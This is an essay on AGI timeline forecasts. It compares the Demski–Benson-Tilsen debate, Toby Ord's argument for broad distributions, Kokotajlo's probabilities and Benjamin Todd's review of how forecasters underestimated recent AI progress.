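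He also found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. The slower growth matters more than the gap itself, because a fixed gap would not change the doubling time. But the period is only a few months long, and OpenAI's researchers may have given AI harder tasks as it improved.

Lifland and colleagues published their update five days after the METR report. They said the update might contain modelling errors but doubted that these would change the conclusion. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi wrote that the evidence had already been strong before the report, but he still gave less than a 50 percent chance of an automated researcher in 2027.

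## The argument over how wide a timeline forecast should be

Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen both want AGI research to stop because they think it could kill everyone, but in 2025 they disagreed about when AGI might arrive. Demski first gave a 50 to 60 percent chance that it would arrive by about 2030, while Benson-Tilsen gave 1 percent or less. By the end of their written exchange, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski had come down to about 30 percent.

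Demski and Benson-Tilsen had in mind an AI that could do almost anything better than people can. Demski preferred to call it superintelligence because he thinks today's systems are already fairly general. Benson-Tilsen objected that half of their argument was about whether today's systems are general.

### What the success of current systems implies

Demski began by comparing language models with students. He said GPT-1 wrote at roughly elementary-school level in 2018, GPT-4 was like an undergraduate in every subject at once in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus was like a graduate student in 2024. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that one might expect the models to stall there because they learn mostly from text written by people. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

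Demski then argued that AI companies keep finding ways to raise the limit on what their models can do. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. One that also learns from people's ratings can at best match their ability to recognize a good answer. Reasoning models practise on problems with checkable answers, so their limit is whatever people can test. Companies had made two such changes in four years. Demski also thought that even an uncreative AI could speed up research by finding and combining every published idea, so that a design that once took generations of graduate students 30 years to build might take weeks.

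Benson-Tilsen thinks general intelligence probably depends on several algorithmic ideas, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of them. People trying to build a bridge will probably succeed eventually, but predicting the year requires knowing what they still need to work out. In his view, the recent gains came from training models on humanity's accumulated writing, which companies can do only once. He accepts that AI could speed up the relevant research somewhat, but doubts that it would more than double the pace. Most scientists never have the kind of idea he means, so he thinks giving them more free time wouldn't help much.

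Benson-Tilsen's argument is stronger on dates alone. Demski said that if training runs grew as expected but nothing else changed, he would give no more than a 10 percent chance by July 2030. At least two-thirds of his final 30 percent estimate therefore depended on improvements that companies had yet to find.

### Which abilities may be missing

Benson-Tilsen thinks the main ability language models lack is forming ideas for themselves. A child works out what a chair is mostly unaided and later attaches the word to it, while a language model takes the concept from people's writing. Models also need far more data than people do, and a person with a model's knowledge could do much more with it. He agrees that language models are surprisingly intelligent, but he thinks their success also shows that tasks such as holding a conversation need less general intelligence than we had assumed.

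Demski accepted much of this. He had found that models could explain category theory, a branch of mathematics, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a new way. He saw this as a difference of degree that larger models and better training could reduce. He also worried that critics would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

Benson-Tilsen partly answered that worry by predicting that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. If the proofs that OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 hold up, they count against his general picture, but they don't refute the prediction about concepts, since most of them answer questions people had already asked.

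### Obstacles that nobody has named

A listener at an earlier live debate between the two compared Demski's reasoning to a game of whack-a-mole. Demski could suggest a way around each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen named, but after enough rounds Demski should expect there to be others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that companies can try again whenever they fail. This is a good reason to expect eventual success but a weak reason to expect it by 2030, because every failed attempt takes time. He also thought that spending on computing could not keep growing at its current rate beyond about 2030, which limits how many attempts companies can make at the current pace.

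Failing to name an obstacle is evidence that none exists only if people would probably be able to name it if it existed. In the 1950s, the founders of AI could not have listed all of the many obstacles between their programs and general intelligence.

Overcoming a named obstacle is also evidence, but it can be weak. One commenter on the dialogue argued that the clearest gap was agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps. He noted that no language model had finished the children's game Pokémon without people adjusting its software along the way, and said that competent agency would raise his confidence in short timelines to at least 75 percent. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play, and in June Claude Fable beat Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But Benson-Tilsen had already written that he wouldn't be very surprised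 if AI soon managed vending machines, so the Pokémon results hardly affect his argument.

Suppose AI had a 90 percent chance of beating Pokémon by mid-2026 if no deep idea was missing, and a 60 percent chance if one was. The victory multiplies the odds that no deep idea is missing by only 1.5. Someone who gave that a 30 percent chance beforehand would move to 39 percent, and someone who gave it 1 percent would move to 1.5 percent. Ten independent results like this would take the second person from 1 to 37 percent, but such results are rarely independent.

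### A low probability can be overconfident too

Benson-Tilsen says that people who don't know which ideas are missing should take a fairly uninformed view and spread their probability over many years. His own figure for 2030 is hard to reconcile with this advice. Spreading the probability evenly over the next century would put 5 percent in the first five years, and getting 1 percent would require spreading it over 500 years. His low number therefore depends on a definite belief that the missing ideas are rare and hard to find, and he has no more measurements to support this than Demski has for the opposite.

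Demski's forecast was wider than it sounds because he expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after 2030, as growth in computing slowed and the failure to reach superintelligence became evidence against current methods. A 30 percent chance over five years is about 7 percent a year. If that rate continued, his median would be around 2035. If it dropped to 2 percent a year after 2030, the median would be around 2047. So a person can take the possibility of AGI by 2030 very seriously and still think it more likely than not to come after 2045.

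Demski also admitted that his forecast depended on whom he had talked to most recently. His median was decades away after he talked with Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked with Daniel Kokotajlo. If a few conversations can move his median that far, his forecast should probably cover both possibilities.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who studies threats to humanity's survival, thinks nearly everyone's forecast should be this wide. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that too many well-informed people disagree for a narrow range to be reasonable. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that equally capable people who disagree with them are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, although in a disagreement between equals the other person does so half the time. The people who disagree also come from different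 fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

Ord also points out that many forecasters, including some known for predicting early dates, already have wide distributions. He shows leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80 percent interval is at least 50 years wide.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away (about 2029 to 2126). An interval this wide is almost impossible to prove wrong, but it still leads to definite advice about planning. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI roughly a one in five chance of arriving sooner. Even if the book would then be worthless, it keeps about 80 percent of its expected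 value.

### What a single year leaves out

Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI soon, but his early 2026 forecast, which Ord reproduces, spans decades. He was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term.

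| When the AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Most people who hear "2030" will think of something like 2029 to 2031. They won't learn that Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance of arrival within about a year and a 10 percent chance of a wait of more than 25 years. A government that planned only for 2030 would be unprepared for either.

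Press reports can leave out the same information even when they give a range. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that AI 2027 had moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. Those years almost exactly match the next presidential term, so by Kokotajlo's own figures his milestone had only a 35 percent chance of falling within them.

These figures are now out of date. In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that Kokotajlo had written that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". To move from 10 percent to more than 50 percent, a forecaster needs evidence at least nine times as likely if the early date is right as if it is wrong. Kokotajlo may have changed his mind by less than this, because an AI could take over AI research before it matched top experts at nearly everything. He seemed to reverse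 himself to people who had heard only "2030", although his full distribution had included some chance of 2027.

### Three mistakes on Ord's list

In July 2026 Ord listed 14 common mistakes about timelines. One is to treat the current benchmark as the last. AI systems keep going from poor scores to near-perfect ones, but nobody knows whether one more kind of ability remains after that or ten. Until the twentieth century, mathematicians spent about half their time on numerical calculation, which machines then took over. From about 1980, software took over most of the algebra too. Neither change brought machines close to general intelligence. If AI now takes over proofs, mathematicians may still have to choose the questions and invent new theories. Ord argues that a high score on proofs can't show how close AI is to doing these things, without claiming that it never will.

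Another mistake is to treat something that could happen as something that will. Ord thinks transformative AI could arrive before the current presidential term ends but probably won't. People who want to warn others tend to repeat only the first part of that view, while those who want to calm them repeat the second. The same confusion arises when a forecast assumes that nothing will slow development. If there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by some year without a slowdown, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would push it past that year, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

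Ord also warns against assuming that AI will gain all its capabilities at the same time. A computer can check millions of attempts at mathematics or programming, but an AI that learned to run a café the same way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. He compares a superintelligent system leaving the data centre to a brilliant new graduate who learns faster than anyone but has never dealt with a business crisis or earned colleagues' trust. He guesses that gaining the experience needed for senior work could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

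The strongest reply to this last point, which Demski took from AI 2027, is that AI doesn't need every ability at once if it first becomes good enough at AI research to help develop the others. This would shorten the delays Ord describes, but some experience, such as living through a recession, takes time however intelligent the system is.

### Todd's evidence that forecasts were too slow

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison suggests that where forecasters centred their ranges was a bigger problem than how wide they made them. Todd reviewed about 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were too optimistic, though he thinks only slightly. He says that anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have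 done pretty well.

The errors went beyond mathematics tests. Most forecasters expected an 80 percent time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but AI had reached that by April. They expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress overall had been slower than in their scenario, AI 2027, but even that scenario was too low on revenue. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

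Todd had often forecast the midpoint between the old, slower trend in benchmark scores and the new, faster one. If the old trend points to a score of 20 percent and the new one to 60, this gives a forecast of 40, which neither trend predicts. He could have shown his uncertainty better by following Ord's advice to keep the whole distribution, giving substantial probability to scores of both 20 and 60.

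### How Todd chose and scored the forecasts

Todd published his comparison in October, when several forecasts were still months from their deadlines. A rising quantity can exceed a forecast for the end of 2026 before the deadline, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until the deadline passes. An early review will therefore find underestimates before overestimates. Todd had forecast $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year. He says this may prove too high, but for now he counts it as within his interval.

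He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within their intervals and two as much too low. If these were 80 percent intervals and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the five about 26 percent of the time. With 90 percent intervals, that would happen about 8 percent of the time. Five forecasts are too few to show that his ranges were too narrow.

Whether forecasts look too low also depends on which questions are chosen. Todd relied mainly on benchmarks and revenue, which rose unusually fast. He notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. An earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research output. Even benchmark forecasts haven't always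 been too low. In AI Digest's survey about 2025, the median forecasts were close to the actual results on most tests.

A different sample includes more forecasts that were too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of that year his company would have AGI, defined as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could, but it did not. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would complete more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. People make bold claims for many reasons, so this list is no more representative than Todd's.

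Company leaders' forecasts are especially hard to compare with those of the other groups. The panelists answered fixed questions, while the leaders chose what to predict and often used loose terms. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of "the code" does fairly well under Todd's rule if Amodei meant Anthropic's code, and badly if he meant everyone's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Newport judged in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they had not, although they had become very good at programming.

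If an event is predicted to take six months and takes 18, it has taken three times as long. That one-year error seems small, but an AGI forecast wrong by the same factor would be off by several years. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If it took three times as long as the later date implies, it would arrive around the end of 2033.

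### Wide ranges in the wrong place

A forecast can be wide and still give too little probability to the years that matter. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median in the 2050s, is an example. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, that date will be inside both her 80 percent interval and Kokotajlo's from early 2026. But Kokotajlo gave a 63 percent chance of his milestone by January 2033, while Cotra gave hers only a little over 10 percent. A government using Cotra's forecast would have prepared very differently from one using Kokotajlo's.

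Widening a forecast also tends to move its centre later, because AGI can't arrive in the past and most of the added years have to come at the far end. Ord describes his distribution as similar in shape to Kokotajlo's but broader, and its median is eight years later, though the two forecasts are for somewhat different milestones. If forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, as Todd found, widening their ranges could make the centre less accurate. They could instead move more probability to earlier years and keep the long tail.

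How far to move it is much less clear. People who extended the faster trend predicted the following year's test scores well, but the trend doesn't show what score would amount to AGI, and Naam's evidence from inside companies suggests that test scores overstate how well AI does real work.

### How much weight to give each side

Disagreement is a reason to consider several views, but it doesn't show that they are equally credible. Giving equal weight to Benson-Tilsen's 1 percent and Demski's 30 percent produces a forecast of about 16 percent for 2030. Giving Demski's view three times as much weight as Benson-Tilsen's raises the forecast to 23 percent, and reversing those weights lowers it to 8 percent. Ord's argument is most persuasive for people who can't tell which side has the better evidence, and less so for someone who has found a serious flaw in one side's arguments.

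One reasonable compromise is to hold a view but leave room for being wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25 percent chance of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He thinks current trends point towards the early end of that range. He leaves the remaining 25 percent for after 2045, partly because some smart people think dates that late are possible and partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

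Todd's results are a reason to trust some people's forecasts of next year's scores more. They help much less with the dispute between Demski and Benson-Tilsen over whether systems that do well on tests could also come up with the ideas that AGI needs.
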